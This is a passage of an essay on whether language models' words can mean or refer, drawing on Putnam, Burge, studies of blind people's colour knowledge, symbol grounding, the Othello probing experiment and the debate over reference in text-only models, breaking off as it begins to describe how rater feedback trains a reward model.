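Like Bob, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, as he admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, published in 1975 in the same collection as Lewis's paper. His idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech, a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong. He argued that the idea therefore can't be what makes one word apply to elms and the other to beeches.

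### Putnam: relying on experts

Putnam explains this by what he calls the division of linguistic labour, in which speakers divide up the work of using words much as they divide up other work. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the testers need to know the test, because the others can ask them when in doubt. Putnam suggests that every language community has at least some words like this, which most people use by relying on "structured cooperation" with the few who know how to apply them. He thinks many words are like a steamship, which needs a crew, although we tend to think of a word as a tool like a hammer, which one person can use.

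Suppose Bob points at a tree and calls it an elm, and a forester tells him it's a beech. Bob can see the tree as well as she can, but looking harder won't help him, because he doesn't know what to look for. He can still be wrong, because his word "elm" applies to the same trees as hers. If it applied to whatever he called an elm, she would have nothing to correct. Relying on other speakers to determine what your own word refers to is called deference.

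Speakers who defer to others still have to know something themselves. In Putnam's example, there is little point in discussing tigers with someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it's a tiger. English speakers have to know that tigers are supposed to be striped and be able to tell them from leopards, but nobody expects them to tell elms from beeches. How much speakers must know depends on the culture and the topic. Putnam imagines a tribe whose members count as knowing their words for elms and beeches only if they can tell the two trees apart.

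Putnam also requires that the speaker's "total way of being situated in the world" and in the language community connect the word to tigers. A text-only model can easily produce the sentence about stripes, but it is harder to tell whether its words also inherit a connection to tigers from the people who wrote its training text. Putnam couldn't identify an elm, but unlike the model, he had seen plenty of trees.

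### Burge: the patient and the doctor

The forester corrects Bob about a tree that both can see. In a 1979 example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, quoted in an MIT handout, a doctor corrects a patient without either of them looking at anything. The patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better than having liver cancer. He also believes, falsely, that he now has arthritis in his thigh. When he tells his doctor, the doctor replies that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the man "relinquishes his view" and asks what else might be wrong.

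The doctor doesn't need to examine the thigh, since nothing in it could make the patient right. He is wrong because of how doctors use the word "arthritis". This resembles the case in which Alice calls oat drink "milk", but the patient responds differently. He could have said that he used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, kept his belief and found another word for it. Instead he accepts that he was wrong about arthritis, as if he had been thinking all along about the condition doctors call by that name.

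Burge then imagines a community in which doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. A patient there has the same body, history and sensations, and says the same words to his doctor, but what he says is true. Burge concludes that the two men have different beliefs, although nothing inside them differs. He calls his general position anti-individualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* defines this as the thesis that most mental states that represent something depend on more than the individual's own body and other characteristics. Putnam had argued that what a word refers to depends on other people, and Burge extends this to what the speaker thinks.

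McKinsey agrees that the patient "stands corrected and defers to his doctor's linguistic authority", but thinks the example falls well short of showing what people on both sides of the debate have taken it to show. Another possible reply is that the patient had a wider concept of his own, so what he said was true in his sense, and the doctor changed his vocabulary but not his belief. But then we would expect him to go on thinking that his thigh has the same thing wrong with it as his wrists, and to ask for the proper name. Instead he asks what else it might be, which fits Burge's reading better.

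Correction requires only that the patient treat the doctor's use of the word as the standard for his own, which is a weaker claim than Burge's thesis about the mind. He wouldn't defer to just anyone. If a stranger at a bus stop had told him the same thing, he might have waited to hear it from someone medically qualified.

### When to take somebody's word

Philosophers disagree about why it is reasonable to believe what other people say. David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust witnesses because we have found that reports like theirs usually match the facts. This view is called reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. It treats testimony as evidence like any other, so a hearer needs independent support for relying on it. The patient has some, because the doctor's earlier treatments worked and a second doctor agreed. Elizabeth Fricker, a recent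 defender of a related view, argues that a hearer need not investigate every speaker's record but should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject.

The main objection to Hume's view is that hardly anybody has the support it seems to require. C. A. J. Coady pointed out in *Testimony* (1992) that people have personally checked only a tiny fraction of what they have heard. Much of what they would check it against also came from other people. A patient thinks his doctor is qualified because of a certificate on the wall, but he has never investigated the university that issued it. Small children have even less support, because they have to believe much of what adults tell them before they can assess any adult's record.

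Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that experience teaches them when not to. In a 1993 paper, Burge similarly argues that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that somebody presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. On this view, the patient needs no evidence in the doctor's favour as long as there is no good evidence against the doctor. Critics reply that this allows people to be gullible, since a hearer who knows nothing about a stranger also has no reason to doubt them.

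The two views are closer in practice than they sound, because both require the hearer to be somewhat sensitive to whether the speaker is in a position to know, even if the hearer can't check the claim directly. Someone who starts from trust must still be able to recognise a reason to withdraw it, such as learning that the speaker was only guessing. The children with the stickers and cups did roughly this when they gave more weight to a doubt from an experimenter who had looked.

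### Colour without sight

The patient can feel his thigh and Bob can see the tree. Colour is a harder case for a person blind from birth, because her other senses give her no access to it. In a 1690 passage quoted in *Aligning sensations*, John Locke tells of a studious blind man who consulted his books and friends about the names of colours. One day the man boasted that he now understood "scarlet", and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that nobody can get the idea of a colour from words alone.

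The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman challenged this picture in the 1980s with their study of a blind girl called Kelli. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that Kelli knew at four that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white, that grass is green and that her dog was golden. But she was one child, and someone could learn "milk is white" as a phrase without understanding much about colour.

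Research suggests that blind adults know more about visual verbs than the phrases they appear in. In a 2019 study led by Marina Bedny, blind and sighted people judged the meanings of these verbs in nearly the same way. Both groups know that staring is long and intense while peeking is brief, and that a flash is brighter than a glow.

To find out how people acquire knowledge like this, Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and a second sighted group of 35 online. Participants ordered animals by size and height, picked which of three animals differed most in shape from the others, and chose whether an animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. They also sorted 30 cards with animal names in braille or print into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

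If blind people learn mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should agree best with sighted people about whatever is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured this with an index of how consistently the sighted participants labelled their piles:

D = Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the total number of words people used, and n is the number of times each word came up. The index, D, is the chance that two words picked at random from the total are the same. If eight people call an animal "white" and two call it "pale", D is (56 + 2) / 90, or about 0.64.

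| Property | Consistency of sighted people's labels (D) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, even though it was the easiest property to put into words. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people learned what animals look like by memorising descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers, but can't work out that flamingos are pink just from knowing that they are birds.

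The disagreements fit this explanation. When participants chose which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the odd shape, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half also thought that sharks have scales, like other fish. They were right, because sharks have fine scales that are hard to see with the naked eye, but three quarters of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin. If the two groups had argued about sharks, many of the sighted participants should have conceded.

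Kim and colleagues concede they can't fully rule out an explanation closer to Locke's. A blind person told that a statue is round knows roundness by touch, but has no memory of white to attach to the word when told that a polar bear is white. People may also talk little about animals' colours, though the researchers knew of no evidence for this.

### Bananas, stop signs and an imaginary island

Two years later, Kim and other colleagues studied colour directly, with 20 blind and 19 sighted participants. According to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with practically all of the sighted participants. But the groups largely agreed about which kinds of things share a colour. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and that two books might well not.

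Participants could have picked up some of this by hearing people talk about strawberries and stop signs. So the researchers also asked them to imagine discovering a civilisation on a remote island, with objects nobody had ever described. These included an "Enly", a green gem the islanders used for power, and a "Kanpa", a yellow device for spraying chemicals around the home. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgements about whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour. They can't have memorised the colour of Enlies, so they must have applied a general understanding of why natural and manufactured things have the colours they do.

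Their explanations of real colours were similar too. About a third of each group said that a natural object "just is that way", and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears are black and reasoned coherently that the colour would help them absorb heat. The participant had the colour wrong but understood what might explain an animal's colour. Someone who then learned that polar bears are white could drop the explanation about heat and perhaps think of camouflage in the snow.

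That last step is a guess, because these studies tested what people knew and didn't correct anybody. Blind people may also know an object's colour without making much use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but didn't use colour when they sorted them into groups. If someone accepts a correction about the colour of a lemon but never uses it in judging which fruits are alike, they have learned from the correction, but only in a limited way.

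### What word statistics carry

The 2019 animal study started an argument about where blind people's knowledge comes from. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan thought that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. They used programs that learn from ordinary text by predicting which words appear near each other. Such a program gives each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They checked, for example, whether the list for "shark" was closer to the list for "skin" or "feathers".

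The programs classified animals as having skin, scales, fur or feathers well above chance. The similarities they found between animals also correlated with people's judgements about shape, texture and, less strongly, colour. They also recovered much of how animals group into kinds. This grouping matters because a blind person who infers that an animal has feathers because it is a bird must first have learned that it is a bird, and that information may also come from language.

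Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al.*, answered that they had never meant to reject language as a source, but they disagreed about how people learn from it. They doubted that anybody learns that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" and "fur" occur in the same sort of text. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the program, which also made mistakes that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, disputed the claim about language where it was already weakest, on animals' colours.

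Kim and colleagues had the better evidence about people. But we can learn little about today's language models from the goldfish, because the programs that Lewis and colleagues used were far simpler. More recently, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025). They describe this version as trained only on text, which may be too strong, because OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that could also take in images.

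The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape. Having many colours helped one object in each pair do its job, as with a book of fairy tales, but did little for the other, as with an instruction manual. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the first kind of object. On average, an individual blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group and at 0.50 with GPT-4's. On the difference in colours within each pair, GPT-4 was closer to the blind participants (a correlation of 0.60) than to the sighted ones (0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance).

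One sighted participant's explanation was that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", which makes sense from a sighted person but not from a model that has seen no manuals. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 understands why things are colourful in anything like the way the blind participants do, or gets similar results from a vast memory for text. It certainly has such a memory, since it gives the right colour for an axolotl (pink), whereas half of the blind participants in the earlier work didn't say that bananas are yellow.

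### How far the analogy goes

Bob's mistake about the tree, the patient's mistake about his thigh and blind people's knowledge of colour all suggest that a person can be corrected about something without being able to perceive it. A blind woman who thinks polar bears are black is wrong about polar bears, and a sighted friend can correct her in one sentence. It would be absurd to say he had changed only which words she produces.

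But the same woman has probably peeled hundreds of bananas. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2025) reports a study in which people expressed words in silent gestures. Blind and sighted participants might both begin "banana" by pretending to peel one. The groups shared a good deal of knowledge, and their differences were greatest for animals, which people rarely handle. Kelli had never seen that milk is white, but when she learned its colour she already knew milk in other ways. She could taste it, feel it run down her chin and notice when the cup was empty.

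Blind people also act in the same world as those who correct them, and the colours of things can affect what happens to them. If a friend tells a blind man that his shirt is black and he wears it to a funeral, an aunt may tell him it's orange. He can then ask someone else and, if the friend was wrong, be more careful about trusting that friend in future.

This gives him a way to judge who is reliable that doesn't depend on the subject he can't perceive. Suppose that a friend has told him 20 times whether there was a step ahead, and his own feet confirmed the answer 19 times. If the friend is equally reliable about whether a shirt is black, and equally likely to err in either direction, his word counts for

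P(says "black" | black) / P(says "black" | not black) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

If black and not black seemed equally likely beforehand, the blind man should now be 95% confident that the shirt is black. The weak point is assuming that someone who is reliable about steps is also reliable about shirts, since the friend might be colour-blind. But the blind man has at least checked his friend against something other than more testimony, which is the kind of support Hume wanted. A text-only model can compare documents and notice which ones disagree, but it can't check them against anything other than text, as the blind man did with the step.

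People can talk about elms or colours without perceiving them, but these cases don't show that a speaker could do without perception altogether, or that one couldn't. Every person in them still perceives something. Each case removes one kind of access and leaves the rest, including the hearing or touch through which the correction arrives. A text-only model has only what people wrote, often while they were looking at the things it can't see.

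## What text carries about the world

Writers leave traces of what they have seen. A cook writes that the milk goes in before the flour, and a customer complains that the carton leaked in the car. A reader with nothing but such sentences might learn a good deal about milk, or might learn only which words go together. Researchers were arguing about this long before large language models existed.

### The dictionary and the octopus

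In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. She looks up a word and finds only more Chinese words, which she then has to look up too. If she already speaks English, she might eventually work out the meanings, because she knows what people tend to talk about. Someone with no first language would have no way to do this. The example illustrates what Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean anything to a system that can only connect them with other symbols. He proposed that a system has to learn some words by sensing the things they name, and can then learn others from definitions. *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with ChatGPT on the same problem, argues that language models still lack this sensory connection completely. It suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from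 constraints that human language has at a very large scale.

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the problem as a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands chat through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is superb at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. Small talk goes smoothly until the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and nothing in the old messages helps. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

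A current language model would give the person with the bear sensible advice, because it has read far more about bears and sticks than the two people exchanged in their messages. The model may be passing on what people worked out through physical experience, so this doesn't refute Bender and Koller. But the octopus read too little to be a good guide to what large amounts of text contain. The dictionary is a poor guide too, because it consists of definitions, whereas ordinary writing is full of claims that people made because they thought them true.

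### What assertions give away

Bender and Koller raised a similar puzzle about computer code, asking whether a learner that reads any amount of code but never sees a program run could work out what the programs do. One reply is that programmers put tests in their code, such as one that sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3. Because programmers write tests that they expect to pass, the tests reveal information about what the code means. Ordinary writing reveals information in the same way if people are more likely to write what is true than what is false.

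Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much such assertions can reveal. They give the learner more help than any real text would, a perfectly reliable source that answers one kind of question:

same(e₁, e₂ | context) = 1 if e₁ and e₂ have the same value in that context, and 0 otherwise

The learner is allowed any finite number of these questions while it builds an internal representation of each expression. Then, with no further questions allowed, a separate procedure takes two representations and a context and must determine whether the two expressions are equal in that context. If the procedure is always correct, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

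The learner can always succeed if each expression keeps the same value in every context where it makes sense. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent, and simple arithmetic is an example. To represent "2+2", the learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value. It finds "4" and stores that string's position in the list. "3+1" also leads to "4", so it gets the same number. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their numbers match, and the search always ends because the expression itself is somewhere on the list.

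Most languages aren't transparent. "It" can refer to a carton in one sentence and a cat in the next, and programmers use x for different things in different programs. The researchers construct a case in which emulating such a language is impossible. Each language in a family has a hidden number m, which may be infinite, and contains short programs that print whether a number n is less than m. Suppose the learner asks about 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the result is "True" each time. If m is infinite, every further result will also be "True". If m is 1,000,001, these three answers are the same, but the program for n = 1,000,001 prints "False". The learner has to stop asking at some point, so it builds the same representation for both languages and gets one of them wrong. Anyone who knew m could work out every program's result.

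If n can't exceed a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each answer can halve the range in which m might lie. The impossibility comes from requiring perfection in infinitely many contexts, and a person who had only the same answers would fail too. Merrill and colleagues suspect that a similar impossibility holds for natural languages, but they don't prove it.

They also assume in their model that the value of an expression depends only on the text around it. This assumption matters more for the fridge example, because the truth of "There's milk in the fridge" depends on what is in the fridge. They expect this dependence on the world to make the learner's task harder and arguably impossible, because the answers never reveal the state of the world. Even in arithmetic, the learner finds out only which expressions match, so it can tell that "2+2" matches "4" without knowing what number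 "4" stands for.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested real models, rather than ideal learners, on data containing assertions. The models were substantially worse at emulating meaning when the language wasn't transparent, and a test on natural language gave similar evidence.

### Colours, directions and a game board

A proof about ideal learners doesn't show what a particular model learns from the messy text people write. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words inside text-only models with distances in a colour space designed to match how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances corresponded better than chance would explain, especially for warm colours. If "orange" lies nearer to "red" than to "blue" in a model, the model has picked up something about how colours look, although it has only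 the relations between colours and not the colours themselves.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested text-only models on directions the following year. They typed out small grids with a mark in one cell, labelled a few of them with words such as "left", and asked the models to label more. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, could often extend the labels to grids and directions that weren't among the examples, while much smaller models mostly failed. Pavlick explained the purpose of such comparisons in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023). If the concepts of an ungrounded model don't differ measurably from those of a grounded one, there is little reason to say grounding matters for the question at hand. If they do differ, the two can't be equally good models of the human mind, and data from people should show which is better.

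The board game Othello provides a more direct look inside a model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, known as a probe, to identify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, and it made few errors. To test whether the model used this information, they altered the activity to represent a different position. The model then predicted moves that were legal in that position.

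The Othello experiment is the kind that Millière and Buckner ask for, and it is strong evidence against the idea that predicting symbols can only produce knowledge about symbols. But Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no amount of writing about fridges determines what is in Alice's fridge tonight. The experiment suggests that a model can learn how fridges and milk generally behave, and could use that knowledge once somebody had described the situation.

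### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 features. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, weren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or foot. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

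The researchers asked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. For each model, the table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that it agreed less closely.

| Model | Training data | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
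| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models fell short on every feature to do with the senses or movement, but their ratings weren't random. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, a 2023 preprint of the study, reports that the correlation between GPT-3.5's average ratings and people's was above 0.90 for pleasantness, 0.38 for foot and leg movements, and 0.27 for vision. GPT-4 reached 0.76 for vision. It improved most on GPT-3.5 for the features most closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% between PaLM and Gemini. Training on images is a likely reason for the improvements, but the companies disclosed little about how else the models differed.

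A model has never smelled a flower, so when it rates how much people experience flowers by smell, it is predicting their answers to a questionnaire. It can predict these badly and still be right that roses are fragrant and that milk goes sour. The study shows that text is a poor source for how strongly people associate things with their senses and movements. It doesn't show whether a model can be right or wrong about roses, which is what matters for correction.

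In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. Although the model also takes images, its ratings initially matched people's poorly. The researchers used each set of ratings to calculate how similar pairs of words were, and the two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.192. Training on English ratings raised the correlation to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.577 for English words, and also improved the match on movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

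Feedback given only as text and numbers evidently helped the model a lot here. But when the researchers presented human judgements in a question-and-answer format instead, very little carried over to the rating task. On a measure of how closely its ratings for individual words matched people's, the model scored 0.16 both before and after that training, compared with 0.41 after training on English ratings. This suggests that much of what the model learned from the ratings was how people fill in a particular kind of form.

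*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also shows a difference between having information and using it. The researchers tested 21 models on abstract words, first by asking for the properties or situations that came to mind. A person who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers for 293 words into four categories, including emotion and verbal association, and checked whether models used each category for the same words as people did. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, whereas the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did.

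When asked to rate words for emotion, colour and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between people. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing properties, and image input didn't close the gap. So the models had much of the information but didn't use it unprompted. Similarly, most blind people in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit but didn't use them to sort it. Post-trained models did somewhat worse than base models, so the shortfall may not be due entirely to the text.

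### Words with histories

None of these experiments shows whether a model's word "milk" refers to milk. On one influential view they couldn't, because what a word refers to doesn't depend on how well the speaker represents that thing. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen apply this view to language models. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it.

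Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and that sentence contained the mistake. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the name refers to Peano, because Luke got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen call this the word's natural history. The idea comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke and from Putnam, who used it to explain how he could talk about elms.

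A language model learns from strings with such histories. A model that trains on Luke's sentence and then repeats it has no experience of Peano, but neither does Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether the model's word refers depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They take its ability to join in ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that the word refers. They also leave open whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

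Izzy, their last example, is closer to a text-only model than any of the people in the studies of blindness. He has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes messages like "Get me out of here!" as well as the one about Peano. They expect most people to accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano.

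They are probably right about the reaction, but Izzy has a human brain and apparently wants to get out. Readers may count him as a speaker because they assume he means something by what he writes. If so, the example shows that reference is possible without perception, but leaves open whether it is possible without intentions.

### Copies and new names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald explored a way for a model's words to have meaning even if the model has no intentions and belongs to no community of speakers. A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopied letter means what the original meant. A model's sentences are often new rather than copied whole. But according to a passage that Søgaard quotes in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), a model copies individual tokens and combines them in ways that are "causally sensitive" to whether its training text was intelligible, and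 the result is "derivatively meaningful".

Lederman and Mahowald also found a serious problem for this account, which is that models can introduce new names. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot to name the sourdough starter in her fridge. The chatbot suggests "Clementine" and adds that Clementine needs feeding. The training text includes people and fruit with that name, but nobody has ever used it for Alice's starter, so it has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Yet if Alice replied that Clementine had flour an hour ago, it would be natural to say that she had corrected a false claim about her starter. One explanation is that the model has beliefs and intentions after all, at least in the undemanding sense that attributing them explains its behaviour well. Another is that Alice gave the name its reference when she took up the suggestion. That explanation works for Clementine, but it is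 less convincing if a model invents a name and says something false with it before anyone has replied.

### The case for meaninglessness

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words mean nothing unless their producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. To support the first premise, it describes a speaker, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false. Her statement is false because she meant the animal, even though her listeners would never guess that.

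Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the appeal to word histories by arguing that borrowing a word also takes an intention. Kripke himself wrote that someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor, even though the people they got it from were. Luke's word refers to Peano because he uses it as the writer of his source did. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need an intention of this kind, as long as a small child could have it without being able to describe it. They leave open whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to talk like everybody else wouldn't settle whether a given use of "bat" refers to an animal. They also think word histories can't settle which of the millions of people called Muhammad a model's output is about.

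Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have intentions are weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it means. That is true of the numbers that enter the first layer, but attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research finding that BERT, an early language model, represented different senses of a word in different places. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that since developers train models to predict tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about which tokens go together. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference, from training objective to ability, a fallacy.

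Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition makes their position harder to defend. They say an implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to the things it is about and vary with their properties, and an implicit intention is a connection from such representations to behaviour. Sita doesn't have to tell herself that she means the mammal. The Othello model came close to meeting this definition on a small scale. Its internal states tracked the squares, and its moves changed when researchers altered those states. The model isn't a counterexample, because it had no beliefs about what words mean. But it suggests that experiments could find implicit intentions in a model, and that nobody can rule them out from how models work in general.

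Hattiangadi and Schoubye's further argument against the comparison with copying shows less than they suppose. They imagine people who write exactly what English speakers write but mean wildly different things by it. A model trained on their text would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that it responds to statistics and not to whether anybody could understand the text. But if people began to use "milk" for petrol, they would stop writing that milk is good on cereal, and the statistics would change. The text could stay the same only if everything else were reinterpreted to match, and Montminy argued, using the example of bananas and the stimulations that come from them, that this sort of ambiguity affects people too.

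Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still explain why chatbots are useful. A reader who finds "a bat is stuck in the window" spelled out in ant tracks can pretend that somebody wrote it, and will think of an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They call what the reader gets this way ersatz meaning. Similarly, if a user asks a chatbot which mammals can fly and the answer mentions bats, the user learns most by reading "bats" as the name of the animal.

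### What each position leaves to correct

Søgaard sorts the positions in the debate by the kind of meaning they grant language models. Inferential meaning comes from inferences within language, which hyper-inferentialists emphasise, while referential meaning connects words to things. He identifies five standard positions and adds a sixth.

| What a model's words have | Source of any reference | Who defends it |
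|---|---|---|
| No meaning | None | Bender and Koller |
| Inferential meaning only | None | Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill |
| Both kinds | Internal structure that matches the world | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Both kinds | Histories of words | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
| Both kinds, but only in chatbots | Feedback from people | Patrick Butlin; Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière |
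| Both kinds | Internal structure and histories | Søgaard |

He suspects that those who deny models any meaning would, if pressed, grant them inferential meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny them even that. They argue that "and" is meaningless in a model's output, because the rules for "and" also describe an electrical circuit, and it is a word only when the sentences it joins are meaningful.

To support the idea that words can refer through a model's internal structure, Søgaard points out that programs can match the word representations of two languages, and so produce a bilingual dictionary, without seeing any translations. This works because the words for dogs, cats and cars stand in similar relations in both languages. He calls the result weak reference because it connects a model with other representations of the world, not directly with the world. His main objection to relying on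 words' histories alone is that it is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would still have words with the right histories. He therefore thinks that both sources of reference matter, with structure more natural for colours and histories more natural for names.

Suppose that a model answers Alice's question with "Uganda lies south of Rwanda," and Bob objects. If the words don't refer to anything, the model made no false claim for Bob to correct. He can still complain that the output misleads anyone who reads it as English, and developers can adjust the model in response. The model would then be much like the kitchen thermometer, except that the thermometer at least responds to the temperature in the kitchen.

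If the model's words have only inferential meaning, Bob can catch it in a contradiction. For example, if it says that Uganda is south of Rwanda, it shouldn't then deny that Rwanda is north of Uganda. But Bob couldn't correct a model that got the geography consistently wrong, because nothing would connect its words to the countries.

Internal structure supplies that connection but makes the diagnosis harder. The model might have swapped the two names throughout, so that it also gives Uganda the capital, neighbours and lake shore that belong to Burundi. Its "Uganda" then fits Burundi best. If fit determines reference, its sentence about Rwanda's neighbour was true, and what needs correcting is its use of a name. If history determines reference, "Uganda" still means Uganda, so the sentence was false and Bob was right to object. The second account is closer to how people treat Luke, and it seems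 better for the names of countries. But even if the sentence was false, that doesn't show that the model believed it. A misprinted atlas can also contain a false sentence about Uganda, and crossing it out corrects the atlas without changing anyone's beliefs.

The view that only chatbots have reference has the odder consequence that a base model and a chatbot could produce the same sentence about Uganda, and only the chatbot's would be false. Søgaard considers this absurd, because post-training might happen to leave the weights unchanged, and then one of two identical models would have reference and the other wouldn't. But that needn't worry anyone who accepts Burge's conclusion that two patients with identical bodies can have different beliefs. If defenders of the chatbot-only view are right, feedback from people helps make a model's sentences claims about the world, as well as correcting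 them, so it matters a lot what that feedback responds to.

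## Feedback during training

When a company pays people to rate a model's answers, a rater typically sees a question with two answers and clicks on the one she thinks is better. The developers use her click, along with many thousands of others, to change the model's weights. The click doesn't record what she knows about the subject or whether she checked a source before choosing.

### From a click to the weights

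Suppose the question is which country lies south of Rwanda, and the two answers are "Burundi" and "Uganda". Developers first use the raters' clicks to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. The usual assumption is that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

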